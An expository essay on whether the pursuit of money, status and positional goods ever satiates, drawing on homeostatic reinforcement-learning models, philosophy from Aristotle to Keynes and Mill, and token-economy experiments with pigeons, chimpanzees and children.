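# Money, status and positional goods: whether these human pursuits ever satiate

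## What satiation means and why these pursuits are a puzzle

Satiation occurs when a person or animal has had enough of something, and the motive to get more or the benefit of having more falls to zero. In the standard example, a thirsty person drinks two glasses of water, stops, and would pay nothing for a third. The pursuit of money and social standing often seems to have no such stopping point. People who own more than they could spend in a lifetime keep earning, and people near the top of a profession keep competing for the few places above them. Philosophers noticed this contrast more than two thousand years ago. It is also a problem for psychology and neuroscience, because an influential family of theories traces reward to internal needs such as thirst, which can be fully met.

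Money, status and positional goods are different things, though the same person often pursues all three. Money is a generalized reinforcer, which means that people learn to value it and can exchange it for many other things they value. Status is the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that other people give someone. A person can have money without status, like a miser with a secret hoard, or high status without much money, like a respected village doctor on an ordinary salary. A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. The largest house on a street, for example, loses its distinction when a neighbour builds a larger one. Because the three differ, evidence that one of these pursuits never ends is weak evidence about the other two.

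### Reward as the relief of a need

Food and water are primary reinforcers, outcomes that strengthen behaviour without the animal having to learn about them first. But Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that an animal receives only sensations from the world, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself what they are worth. According to *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, this is true even of food and drink, and evolution has presumably supplied the internal machinery that values them.

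One answer is that an outcome is worth the amount of need it removes. The psychologist Clark Hull made this the leading theory of motivation in the 1940s, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave it a modern mathematical form. Each regulated variable in the body, such as water or temperature, has a set-point, the level that the regulating system works to restore. Drive is a measure of how far the variables lie from their set-points:

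D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set-point, and n and m are constants that bend the curve. The reward of an outcome is then

reward = drive before − drive after.

The simplest useful case has one variable and a squared distance, so drive is D = h², where h is now the deficit. Suppose a person is 3 units short of water, so drive is 9. The first unit of water cuts the deficit to 2 and drive to 4, for a reward of 5. The second unit gives a reward of 3 and the third a reward of 1. A fourth unit pushes the body one unit past its set-point, which raises drive to 1 and leaves the drinker worse off by 1.

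The three useful units give a total relief of 9, which equals the drive the person started with. Relief is limited by the person's deficits, so drinking differently cannot raise the total. Each intermediate level of drive is subtracted as the "after" of one unit and added as the "before" of the next, so it cancels out of the sum.

Deficits come back, however. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, noticed that the original model left this out: its internal state stayed put whenever the agent did nothing, so an agent could reach the set-point once and never act again. Their version lets the state drift, as a real body does. A body that loses 3 units of water a day and gets them back collects 9 units of relief a day, or 9,000 in a thousand days, and the count has no upper limit. The accounting rule becomes

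total relief = drive at the start + all later rises in drive − drive at the end.

The theory therefore puts no limit on lifetime reward, and it is consistent with a person drinking for seventy years. A counterexample would be someone who keeps pursuing a reward with no present or foreseeable deficit.

Nor can an agent in this model get rich by making itself thirsty. A rise in drive counts as a punishment, so 9 units of thirst followed by 9 units of relief come to nothing. If the agent also discounts the future, valuing a reward one step away at 0.9 of its face value, the trade loses 0.9. Keramati and Gutkin proved the general result. For any path that ends at the set-point,

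discounted reward = D(start) − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives,

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever behaviour collects the most discounted reward therefore also keeps the body closest to its set-points over time. In the water example with γ = 0.9, drinking one unit per step earns 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 = 8.51, while gulping all three at once earns the full 9. Without discounting the two come out equal, and the agent has no reason to hurry.

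Real animals complicate this. In a 1969 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use to test their model, thirsty animals could peck a key for water, delivered either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Only those that received it by mouth learned to peck. But when animals received water by both routes, they stopped at the same total amount whatever the proportions. In the model, animals use taste to predict relief from thirst and learn from that prediction, but they stop because of their body's actual water level. The prediction can be wrong, which may be why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

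Very tasty food is a harder case, because people eat it even when they are full. Keramati and Gutkin handle it by adding a bonus to the reward that doesn't depend on need. If the bonus is 4 per unit in the water example, the reward is 3 for the fourth unit, 1 for the fifth and −1 for the sixth, so the drinker overshoots by two units and then stops. A pleasure unconnected to any need is therefore not enough to make a pursuit endless. It only moves the stopping point, as long as overshooting hurts more the further it goes. Drinking too much water does hurt in that way, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for having too much money.

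### Four curves that people confuse

Arguments about whether money satiates often go wrong because the two sides have different curves in mind for how total benefit changes with the amount a person has. Total benefit can rise to a peak and then fall, as it does with water, or it can level off at a plateau. It can also rise forever, either approaching a ceiling it never reaches or with no ceiling.

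| Shape | Example | Gain when c goes from 1 to 2 | Gain when c goes from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, then decline | 9 − (3 − c)² | 3 | −240 |
| Plateau | c up to 3, then constant | 1 | 0 |
| Always rising, with a ceiling | −1/c | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Always rising, no ceiling | log c | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Strictly speaking, only the peak and the plateau are satiation. With −1/c, utility keeps rising, but any increase in c beyond 100 adds less than 0.01. With log c, each doubling of c adds the same utility for a poor person as for a billionaire.

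The two rising curves look similar but imply very different behaviour. Suppose someone is offered a coin toss in which tails halves everything they own. A person whose benefit follows log c will accept if heads more than doubles what they own. A person whose benefit follows −1/c will refuse however large the prize, because their benefit has a ceiling and any gain below it is too small to make up for the loss. This second person still never has enough in the strict sense, since having more would always benefit them.

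Diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit adds less value than the one before, fits more than one curve, so it doesn't settle which is right. The water drinker's 5, 3, 1 fits it, as do log c and −1/c, and the plateau fits too if the early units are allowed to be worth the same. Juechems and Summerfield show that the homeostatic model yields diminishing marginal utility, but a theory in which nobody ever has enough can also yield it. Even if a second million matters less than the first, the tenth may or may not matter at all.

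Economists routinely assume non-satiation, usually in a deliberately weak form called local non-satiation. It holds that for any bundle of goods a consumer might have, there is another bundle, as close to the first as one likes, that the consumer prefers. The preferred bundle need not contain more of everything, and the improvement can be arbitrarily small. A consumer who has enough water still satisfies the assumption if slightly better shoes would appeal. The economist Geoffrey Jehle explained in an online reply, *Question about local non satiation* (2002), that the axiom, together with continuity, ensures that a consumer's best affordable bundle lies on the budget line and not inside it, so the consumer spends the whole budget. Economists use the assumption because it helps them prove theorems. They did not derive it from observing rich people.

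### Asking, working and benefiting

A person can also have "enough" in three senses. Their wanting satiates when they ask for no more, their effort when they stop working for more, and their benefit when more no longer improves their wellbeing. With water, all three usually happen within minutes of one another, so the distinction rarely matters. With other goods, one can happen without the others.

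*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 rat experiment that separates effort from benefit. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then fed one group until it was full and left the other hungry. While the lever was disconnected from the food supply, both groups pressed it equally often. When it delivered food again, the full rats gave up after a few trials. Food had been of little use to them since they became full, but they had only ever eaten it hungry, and they had to taste it on a full stomach before their behaviour changed.

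Those rats are an imperfect analogy for a self-made millionaire who keeps pursuing money because it was precious when they were poor. The rats corrected themselves almost as soon as they got feedback, while the millionaire continues despite years of it.

People can also keep wanting something after it stops benefiting them. On one theory of addiction that Rigoli describes, an advanced addict craves a drug intensely but gets little pleasure from taking it. People can also stop working for more money while they still want it, like an employee who goes home at six but would accept a raise. Work takes time and energy, so people stop when another hour isn't worth it to them, which can happen long before more money becomes useless to them. They then count as satiated by the effort test but not by the wanting test. Someone who reports that the rich "never have enough" has usually observed only one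 of effort, wanting and benefit, most often effort.

### Aristotle and Keynes

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle had a theory of why people keep pursuing wealth. He contrasted running a household with making money through trade. A household needs only enough goods to live well, just as a craftsman needs only tools of the number and size that suit his work. Trade for money has no such limit, because accumulation is itself the end. More generally, he held that people pursue ends without limit, while the end limits the means. A doctor wants as much health as possible for the patient, but not as much medicine as possible. Aristotle thought people slide from one art into the other without noticing because both use money.

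He also offered a second explanation, that people want unlimited means because they have unlimited desires for bodily pleasure. This explanation is weaker because it doesn't say why those desires would be unlimited, and desires for bodily pleasure are the ones that do seem to satiate.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes separated absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours' situation, from needs they feel only if meeting them puts them above their neighbours. Needs of the second kind "may indeed be insatiable", he wrote, because they rise with the general standard of living. He expected most people to satisfy their absolute needs within a century, given a standard of living four to eight times higher and no great wars or population growth. By "satisfied" he meant that people would prefer to give their further energies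 to non-economic purposes, which could be true even if more money would still do them some good.

Keynes also thought that future generations would consider the love of money as a possession, rather than as a means to the enjoyments of life, "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He therefore had Aristotle's explanation as well as his own, and he expected people to stop honouring this disorder once accumulation was no longer useful. His century ends in 2030, and the fifteen-hour working week he imagined is not in sight. Skidelsky, in *How Much Is Enough*, argues that richer societies are instead likely to become more acquisitive, because relative wants grow stronger as wealth increases. If so, Keynes went wrong by basing his forecast on absolute needs, even though he had distinguished them from the desire for superiority, which he saw might have no limit.

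### Whether internal needs can explain it

The need-based view can explain some saving, because people and animals act ahead of their needs. A person can fill a water bottle without being thirsty. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a signal before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop faded, because the rats had learned to warm up in advance. When the signal came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. People who save for old age are also preparing for a need they expect. But the hunger and cold that one person can expect in a lifetime are finite, and a billionaire has provided for them many times over.

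A second reply is that people learn to value money. Keramati and Gutkin put money in the same category as a light that predicts food, because it reduces no drive itself and gains its value through learning, from the things it leads to. They acknowledge that they have no similar explanation for social rewards, which have no known regulatory system, and they call this a key challenge for the theory. So by their own account, the theory did not cover status in 2014.

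Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn new set-points for financial stability or professional standing, and that progress towards these goals is rewarding in the way that drinking is. They admit that a set-point for wealth seems odd, given how often wealth fails to reduce the desire for more. Their best evidence is that taxi drivers tend to work until they have earned a fixed sum and then go home, even on days when customers are plentiful. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the same driver returns the next morning and may well want a bigger total every year. Reaching a daily target is more like finishing a meal than reaching a level of wealth at which a person would be content.

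*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) nevertheless supports the idea that financial goals act as set-points. It cites recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus, a brain region that monitors bodily needs, track an animal's social state in a similar way. That evidence concerns social contact, which an animal may well get enough of, and it may not apply to rank.

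Learned set-points can also explain too much. If a theorist can always place the set-point a little above what a person already has, no behaviour by a miser or social climber could count against the theory. It needs independent evidence of where the set-point lies, such as a target that people name beforehand and a visible change in them when they reach it.

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defends a rival view that does without set-points. It holds that people put food, money, safety and social gains on a single scale of value and choose whichever option scores highest. On this view, the rich person who keeps earning is not an anomaly, but the theory needs another explanation for why the thirsty person stops drinking.

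These pursuits test the idea that all reward comes from internal needs. That idea is hard to defend if people go on wanting money or rank when they have no present or foreseeable need and no goal they could have named in advance. It can still hold if the apparently endless pursuits are driven by deficits, including deficits that other people keep reopening.

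## How money gets its value from the things it buys

Money doesn't satisfy any need by itself, so people learn its value from what it buys. Psychologists call anything that gains its value this way a conditioned, or secondary, reinforcer. They have studied the process mostly with tokens, such as poker chips or small lights, which an animal or person earns by working and later exchanges for food, water or toys. An experimenter can control everything the tokens buy and how much of those things the subject already has, which is nearly impossible with money.

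### How a light becomes worth working for

Thrailkill (2013), in *Token reinforcement and resistance to change*, sets out the traditional account, in which a neutral object repeatedly comes before food, the animal learns that the object predicts food, and the object then strengthens whatever behaviour produces it. Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons’ Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, trained pigeons in this chain backwards, starting from the food. A hungry pigeon first learned to eat from a food hopper, and then to peck a green square on a touchscreen that delivered food. Next the square became a token, which was small, flashed, and appeared in a different place each time, but still brought food with one peck. The bird then had to earn the token by pecking a solid green square elsewhere on the screen. When the number of pecks required was raised,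 the pigeons eventually pecked hundreds of times for a single token.

People often don't need this training because explaining the rules is usually enough, as Russell (2013) notes in *Using Progressive Ratio Schedules to Evaluate Edible, Leisure, and Token Reinforcement*. When it isn't, teachers hand over a few tokens and let the person spend them at once. Pairing doesn't always produce a strong reinforcer, though. Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals* summarises a 2023 experiment that compared tokens paired with a reward, unpaired tokens, and the reward itself. The paired tokens seemed to work, but less consistently than the reward did.

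A token that buys only food should be worth nothing to an animal that is full. If the animal can exchange the same token for food or water, the token becomes a generalized reinforcer and should keep its value when only one of the two needs is met. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1953 that generalized reinforcers should be stronger and more durable than specific ones, because the organism is more likely to lack at least one of the things they lead to (as reported in DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014, *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*). Money, one of his examples, can keep its value for a person who has just eaten because that person may still have rent to pay.

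People often shorten the claim to "a generalized reinforcer works whatever the organism currently lacks", but this version doesn't cover an organism that lacks nothing.

### A token that buys two things

The squared measure of drive makes the difference exact. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 2 units short of water, and the two deficits simply add:

D = 3² + 2² = 13.

Each token buys one unit. A food-only token can reduce only the first term, but the animal can spend a general token on whichever unit brings more relief.

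| Token | Value if it buys only food | Value if it buys food or water |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 5 (food) |
| 2nd | 3 | 3 (food or water) |
| 3rd | 1 | 3 (the other one) |
| 4th | 0 | 1 |
| 5th | 0 | 1 |
| 6th | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 13 |

The animal spends its first general token on food, because a unit of food cuts drive by 5 and a unit of water would cut it by only 3. It is then 2 units short of each, so the next two tokens are worth 3 apiece and the two after that are worth 1 apiece. Spending a sixth token on either would push the body past a set-point, but the animal doesn't have to spend it, so the token is worth zero rather than a negative amount.

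If the animal eats its fill beforehand, food-only tokens become worthless, while general tokens are still worth 3 and then 1, which is what Skinner predicted. If the animal also drinks its fill, general tokens become worthless too, so making tokens general delays satiation but doesn't prevent it.

With more needs, the same decline takes more tokens. If there are a hundred needs, each 3 units short, the first hundred tokens are worth 5 each, the next hundred 3 each, the next hundred 1 each, and the 301st nothing. Someone who had earned only ninety tokens would have seen no decline in the value of a token, and might reasonably conclude that it would never fall.

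The arithmetic simplifies by treating the deficits as independent. DeFulio and colleagues found that pigeons short of only one commodity sometimes bought the other as well, even though it was free in their home cages, and that purchases of food and water tended to rise and fall together. This interaction would change the numbers in the table, but there would still be a point beyond which extra tokens had no use.

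### What would make the demand endless

Needs that return, as thirst does, could sustain the demand for tokens, but only up to a limit if tokens can be saved. An animal that can use five tokens a day for fifty years needs only about 91,000 of them, and once it has that many, it has no reason to earn another.

An uncertain future is a better reason to accumulate. Suppose an emergency may strike next year, with a one-half chance that it calls for at least one token, a one-quarter chance of at least two, a one-eighth chance of at least three, and so on. Each token the animal is short raises its drive by 8 units. The first token in reserve is then worth 4, because it has a one-half chance of preventing a rise of 8. The second is worth 2, the third 1 and the fourth 0.5. If spending a token today is worth 1.5, the animal should keep two in reserve and spend the rest. Even a hundredth token would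 be worth a tiny amount, because an emergency could be any size, but the whole reserve can never be worth more than 8.

The buffer-stock model of saving, which the economists Angus Deaton and Christopher Carroll developed in the 1990s, applies the same trade-off to a household over many years. The household is impatient, so if its future income were certain it would save nothing, or even borrow. But its income is uncertain, and a bad year with no savings would be very painful. The household therefore saves when its wealth is low, because fear of a bad year outweighs impatience, and spends some of its wealth once it has enough to make that danger remote. After a windfall or a loss, its wealth drifts back towards a target between these two levels, usually a ratio of wealth to normal income.

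This household stops saving when it reaches its target wealth, but it would always like to consume more, because the model assumes that extra consumption is always worth having. If it won a lottery, it would take the money and spend it over the following years.

The target also rises with income. If it is half a year's income, a raise from $40,000 to $80,000 lifts it from $20,000 to $40,000. Someone whose income keeps rising will therefore keep adding to their savings, and may look insatiable, even though their attitude to money hasn't changed. A sufficiently patient household has no target. In the model, its wealth grows without limit if the return on savings fully makes up for its impatience and its income stays risky. Precaution is a good explanation of saving for most people but a poor one for billionaires, since no plausible illness or lost job costs a billion dollars.

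Pigeons also save, in a limited sense. In experiments by DeFulio and colleagues, they could save tokens and exchange several at once. When the birds had to peck 150 times instead of once for an opportunity to exchange tokens, they accumulated more before each exchange. But prices and the food supply were fixed, so the birds had nothing to insure against. They behaved like a shopper who lives far from the shop and buys a week's groceries at a time.

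The remaining possibility is that new wants arise. If the animal in the table has filled both deficits and then acquires a third need, with a deficit of 3 units, its next token is worth 5 again. Money is well suited to meeting new wants because it can buy things nobody had thought of when its owner earned it.

Some evidence suggests that money's value depends partly on the range of things it can buy. *Evaluation of Generalized and Specific Token Reinforcement* (Traxler, 2018) compared tokens for salty snacks, tokens for food and drinks in a small marketplace, and tokens for money on a gift card. Participants valued a token more when it could buy more things, both when they chose between tokens and when they had to work progressively harder to earn them. But the range was fixed in advance, so the experiment didn't test whether new wants keep arising at least as fast as people satisfy old ones,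 which would be necessary for demand to be endless.

### Chimpanzees and pigeons with something to spend

The token experiments began with chimpanzees. In 1936 J. B. Wolfe offered three of them repeated choices between yellow poker chips, which bought water, and black ones, which bought peanuts. The animals had been deprived of either food or water for sixteen hours, and Wolfe switched which one they lacked every two days. According to DeFulio and colleagues, all three generally chose the chips that bought what they lacked, "in harmony with natural drives", in Wolfe's words. The effect was stronger in other chimpanzees that had been deprived of one for twenty-four hours and had consumed the other beforehand. A year later J. T. Cowles published a study of food tokens as incentives for learning. Thrailkill cites both studies as early evidence that an object with no value of its own can motivate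 an animal to perform tasks.

The value of Wolfe's chips closely followed need, as the theory predicts for specific tokens. He had no chip that bought both peanuts and water, so he couldn't test generalized tokens. DeFulio and colleagues say their 2014 study was the first to show a lasting effect of a generalized reinforcer in animals, sixty-one years after Skinner made the claim.

Six pigeons worked in a chamber with a food panel at one end and a water panel at the other. The tokens were rows of small lights. Green ones bought food, red ones bought water, and white ones bought either. In one experiment the birds were short of water but had free food at home. When tokens were available only at the food panel, they earned about two white tokens for every green one, then walked across the chamber and exchanged nearly all of the white ones for water. This is weak evidence that a token gains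 value from buying more than one thing, because white tokens were the only ones there that could buy water.

The comparison was fairer on the water panel, where red and white tokens each took one peck to earn and both bought the water the birds needed. Four of the six pigeons still tended to prefer white, and the average ratio was 3.65 white tokens per red token. But the ratio for individual birds ranged from 0.35 to 10, and DeFulio and colleagues urge caution. In a second experiment, when all the tokens took one peck to earn, the birds as a group had no consistent preference.

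Tan and Hackenberg tested whether generalized reinforcers are stronger, using six new pigeons and a much wider range of prices, from 1 to 1,500 pecks per token. White tokens did best at the lowest price, but as prices rose, demand for food tokens lasted longer. The birds began to cut back sharply at a price of 331 for food tokens, 215 for white tokens and 99 for water tokens, in standardized units. When they chose between two kinds of token, they preferred food tokens to white ones and white ones to water tokens. When each token required more pecks than the last within a session, the three kinds did not differ reliably.

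So the general token wasn't the strongest, though the test was slightly biased against it. A bird had to make one extra peck to choose between food and water, and it was short of both when it worked for white tokens but short of only one when it worked for the others. The birds did make good use of the white tokens' generality, exchanging most of them for water when the alternative was a food token and for food when the alternative was a water token.

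### Taking the needs away

In most of these experiments, at least one need was always unmet. Andrade and Hackenberg (2017), in *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, also tested pigeons whose needs for food and water were both met. They ran ninety-minute sessions with four of the six pigeons from the 2014 study, and each token required five pecks. When the birds had to get all their food and water in the session, they earned 236 tokens on average. When food and water were also freely available at home, they earned 44, or 81 percent fewer, and spent nearly all of them on food.

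This is the closest test of what happens to a generalized reinforcer when the organism lacks nothing, and most of the demand disappeared. Two further tests suggest that the birds probably earned the remaining 44 tokens mostly for the food, rather than for the tokens themselves. When the tokens stopped buying anything, the birds almost stopped earning them within a few sessions, whether or not they had free food at home. And when Andrade and Hackenberg removed the token lights but left the food and water available, the birds with free food at home kept working at 78 percent of their previous rate. The food still took little work to get and was perhaps still pleasant, as extra helpings can be to someone who isn't hungry.

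The one contrary result is a 1987 experiment by Lubinski and Thompson, cited by Andrade and Hackenberg. A flashing light that had previously gone with food and water kept an animal performing a task even when it was neither hungry nor thirsty. But each test lasted a single session of only five trials. An animal may need longer than that to find out that a reward has lost its use. The full rats, for example, kept pressing a lever until they had tasted the food.

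The 78 percent figure is also relevant to a dispute about whether tokens are rewards. The traditional view is that a token is itself a small reward, while the rival view is that it only guides the animal towards food, like a signpost. If money is only a signpost, people should want it for exactly as long as they want what it buys. If money is itself a reward, they might go on wanting it after that, at least for a while.

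The results from the missing lights fit the signpost view, but Andrade and Hackenberg give reasons for caution. Other lights that came closer to the food still worked, exchange took only one peck, and the food was worth little to birds that could eat at home. In the 2014 study, the pigeons saved up far fewer tokens when they couldn't see the lights, but they might have needed to see their tokens to keep count, so that result isn't conclusive either.

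Thrailkill tried to measure the strengthening effect directly. Pigeons earned food tokens at a high rate when a key was one colour and at a low rate when it was another. Thrailkill then disrupted their pecking by feeding them before sessions. If tokens strengthen behaviour, pecking should decline less under the colour that earned more tokens. It did, but the difference was small, and Thrailkill describes the support as weak. Earlier experiments by Shahan and Podlesnik with a different kind of conditioned reinforcer had found no such difference.

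Tokens may well act as both reinforcers and signals. Tan and Hackenberg point to a 2015 experiment in which tokens acted as reinforcers when the birds had to peck to produce them, and as signals when they indicated that pecking would now be rewarded. On either view, the pigeons' tokens quickly lost their effect on behavior once they could no longer be exchanged for anything.

All of this evidence comes from very few animals, so one unusual bird has a noticeable effect on the conclusion. The three pigeon studies tested twelve pigeons in total, because the 2017 study reused birds from 2014. Hackenberg worked on all three. Across the 2014 and 2017 studies, five of six birds usually preferred general tokens when prices and access were equal, and the sixth consistently preferred specific ones.

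### Children with free snacks

Russell ran a similar test with three children aged seven and eight who had developmental delays. The children solved addition problems for snacks, for time with toys, or for tokens that bought either. The first reward required one problem, the second two, the third three, and so on until the child said "I'm done". The point at which a child stops is called the break point, and a higher one means a stronger reinforcer. Two of the children worked hardest for tokens. Their break points were 6 and 14 for tokens, 4 and 11 for snacks, and 3 and 6 for toys. The third child worked hardest for snacks.

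Russell then let this boy eat as many snacks as he liked for ten minutes before each session. The boy's break point for snacks fell from 10 to zero, while his break point for tokens stayed at 11. He had previously spent all his tokens on snacks, and now he spent them all on toys. This matches the prediction of the two-need example for an animal with no food deficit but another unmet need.

When Russell lengthened the snack period from five minutes to ten, the boy also gained access to every toy and game in the classroom instead of just three. Either change could have kept the tokens attractive. The average number of problems he solved in a token session fell from 164 before the free snacks to 56 during them, but it fell further, to 31, after the free snacks ended, so boredom with arithmetic is a more likely cause of the decline than fullness.

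In the earlier sessions, with five minutes of snacks, the boy worked for tokens up to a break point of 9 and then refused to exchange them for anything on offer. This is the closest any of these experiments come to showing someone earning money he doesn't want to spend. But it happened in a few sessions with one child, and Russell dealt with it by offering him better toys.

Russell, Ingvarsson and colleagues (2017) reported the free-snack test with two children in *Using progressive ratio schedules to evaluate tokens as generalized conditioned reinforcers*. After the children had eaten, break points fell for snacks but not for tokens, and the children chose to work for toys. There has been little follow-up. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities*, a review of research from 2017 to 2025, covered 31 experiments and found that only this one varied access to the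 rewards before a session with tokens.

Neither version gave the children their fill of both toys and snacks. The results therefore support Skinner's claim that a generalized reinforcer still works after one need is satisfied, but they don't show what happens when every need is met. The only evidence on that question is the pigeon experiment, in which demand fell by four-fifths.

### Praise

Skinner also counted attention and approval as generalized reinforcers, because other people's approval tends to come with many other rewards. A 1991 experiment by Vollmer and Iwata, which Russell summarises, suggests that praise still satiates more easily than money, so generality alone may not protect a reinforcer from satiation. They varied how much music, food or praise five men with intellectual disabilities received before a session. The men worked less for a reward after having plenty of it and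 more after going without, and this held for praise as well as for food.

The evidence is mixed, because Russell also lists the 1991 study among those in which access beforehand sometimes made no clear difference. Still, if people can have enough praise for one session, something other than generality must keep them wanting tokens. One plausible reason is that tokens can be saved. A child who doesn't want anything now can keep a token until he does, but he has to enjoy praise when it comes. Praise given before the work starts may also devalue later praise, because praise no longer depends on doing well. The experiment measured how hard the men would work within a session, so it only concerns whether people can temporarily have enough compliments. The men may have wanted praise just as much the next day, and it may be harder to have enough of a lasting reputation than of compliments.

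## When money is wanted for its own sake

The pigeons soon gave up earning tokens that bought nothing, but many writers have thought that people who begin by wanting money for what it buys can end up wanting the money itself. If so, meeting every need that money serves wouldn't end their pursuit of it.

John Stuart Mill wrote in *Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible*, the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and that its worth lies only in the things it will buy. He argued that people associate money with those things for so long that many come to desire it for itself, and often want to possess it more than they want to use it.

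Mill argued that people desire nothing except happiness, so the miser's desire for money itself was a problem for him. He answered that the miser desires money as a part of happiness. G. E. Moore, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), found the contradiction "glaring", since Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a coin is neither. A defender of Mill could reply that the miser enjoys owning the coins. A miser who wants that pleasure should stop when another coin gives no more of it, but one who wants the coins themselves has no such reason to stop.

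### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport turned Mill's observation into a general theory. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree stops depending on its seed, and he called this functional autonomy. A miser may have learned thrift when he was desperately poor, yet hoard more eagerly as he gets older and safer. A businessman who has been secure for years works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, for the sake of his plans.

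William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to instincts, had already raised a good objection to an earlier version of the idea. If practising a means turns it into an end, people should develop a passion for walking and getting dressed, which they practise every day. Allport answered that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A learner is eager to drive, but once driving becomes automatic, it is just a way to get somewhere. Art, science and love keep motivating people, he argued, because nobody ever completes them.

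A person can want money for its own sake and still reach a point where they have enough. Someone could value a fund of a million dollars for itself, reach it, and stop. The pursuit is endless only if the goal is also open-ended, meaning that no attainable amount of success completes it, as with the goal of having more money.

Allport's evidence shows more clearly that old behaviour persists than that it has become independent. In one experiment he cites, an irritant on rats' ears made them scratch, and a month after the experiment began, when their ears had healed, they still scratched more than other rats. In another, rats kept taking a long path to a goal after learning a shorter one, but only for a time. Both results are similar to that of the full rats, which kept pressing a lever until they tasted the food. His human cases are anecdotes, and a present motive could explain each of them.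 The businessman may still get respect, companionship or something to do in the morning from his work.

### Tool or drug

Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, described two ways something with no biological value of its own can become a strong motivator. It can be a tool, which helps a person get something else, or a drug in an extended sense, which acts on a motive without delivering what the motive evolved to secure. Examples of such drugs are saccharin and the cardboard disk that a male grayling butterfly pursues as if it were a female, producing no offspring. They thought that money is both, and that as a drug it stimulates human motives to trade and to play with small objects, even when the owner has nothing to gain from either.

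Their evidence consists of cases in which people care about money in ways that its buying power doesn't explain. In what economists call money illusion, people respond partly to the number on a banknote or payslip, and not only to what the sum will buy. Young British adults thought cash an unsuitable present for their mothers, although it would have let the mothers choose. These findings suggest that money isn't only a neutral tool, but they aren't evidence that people can never get enough of it. A drug in this sense can also satiate, since a person can get enough saccharin.

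The journal published the article with more than twenty commentaries. In one, the psychologist Adrian Furnham questioned whether money is a strong incentive, given research that finds it a poor motivator at work. In reply, Lea and Webley cited a 1953 experiment in which patients hung from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They lasted about 45 seconds unaided, 75 with strong urging or hypnosis, and 110 when the experimenter offered five dollars for beating their record. But five dollars was worth having in 1953, so the result is consistent with both the tool theory and the drug theory.

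Three commentaries argued that ordinary conditioning is enough. In the one most useful for the question of satiation, Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace pointed to avoidance learning. Dogs that have learned to jump a hurdle to escape an electric shock keep jumping long after the experimenter has switched the shocks off, because a dog that always jumps never finds out that it is safe. In the same way, a workaholic who fears poverty may never try stopping, and so never find out that it is safe to stop. This would explain why some rich people, unlike the full rats, never correct themselves.

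Lea and Webley replied that experimenters had found it very difficult to link one token to several rewards, so the idea that money is a generalized reinforcer was only "a plausible speculation". That was a fair reply in 2006, but the later pigeon experiments weaken it because the birds learned to use one token for both food and water. However, the experiments don't support the idea that such a token becomes independent of the rewards it buys.

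Don Ross and David Spurrett complained that the distinction between tools and drugs fits almost anything. Sex would count as a drug because most human sex is recreational, and alcohol would count as a tool because a drink in a bar can lead to children. They added that true misers, who hoard money for its own sake, are extremely rare. Lea and Webley conceded that misers are unusual and that their two theories are classes of theory, useful for sorting explanations. These concessions seriously weaken the drug theory as an explanation of why people in general never have enough.

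Other commentators proposed different motives. Two suggested an instinct for hoarding, since many animals store far more than they need and laboratory rats will hoard even blocks of wood. Lea and Webley replied that most people save less than they intend to. Siegfried Dewitte suggested a desire for independence from other people, which could make money attractive even to someone who can't spend what they have. This is effectively a tool explanation, and it is consistent with satiation, because at some level of wealth a person no longer depends on anyone's goodwill for a living.

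### Chocolates that nobody could take home

In real life it is hard to say when someone has earned too much, because they may be saving for illness, for their children or for a bigger house. Christopher Hsee and three colleagues removed these reasons in the experiments in *Overearning* (2013). Each participant sat at a computer with a headset for two five-minute phases. In the first, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*, they could relax and listen to music, or press a key to interrupt it with an unpleasant noise, which counted as work and earned them chocolates. In the second, they could eat what they had earned but, according to Chicago Booth's *Why You’re Working Too Hard*, couldn't keep the leftovers. They knew all this in advance and were told to make themselves as happy as possible.

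High earners got one chocolate for every 20 noises they listened to, and low earners got one for every 120. On average, according to HuffPost, the high earners predicted they would eat 3.75 chocolates, then earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. They therefore listened to about 215 noises, about 130 of them for chocolates they didn't eat. The low earners listened for about as long but earned fewer chocolates than they had predicted they would eat.

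Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. As further support, they found that participants accumulated less and were happier when the researchers prompted them to think about what would happen to their earnings, or capped the number of chocolates they could earn.

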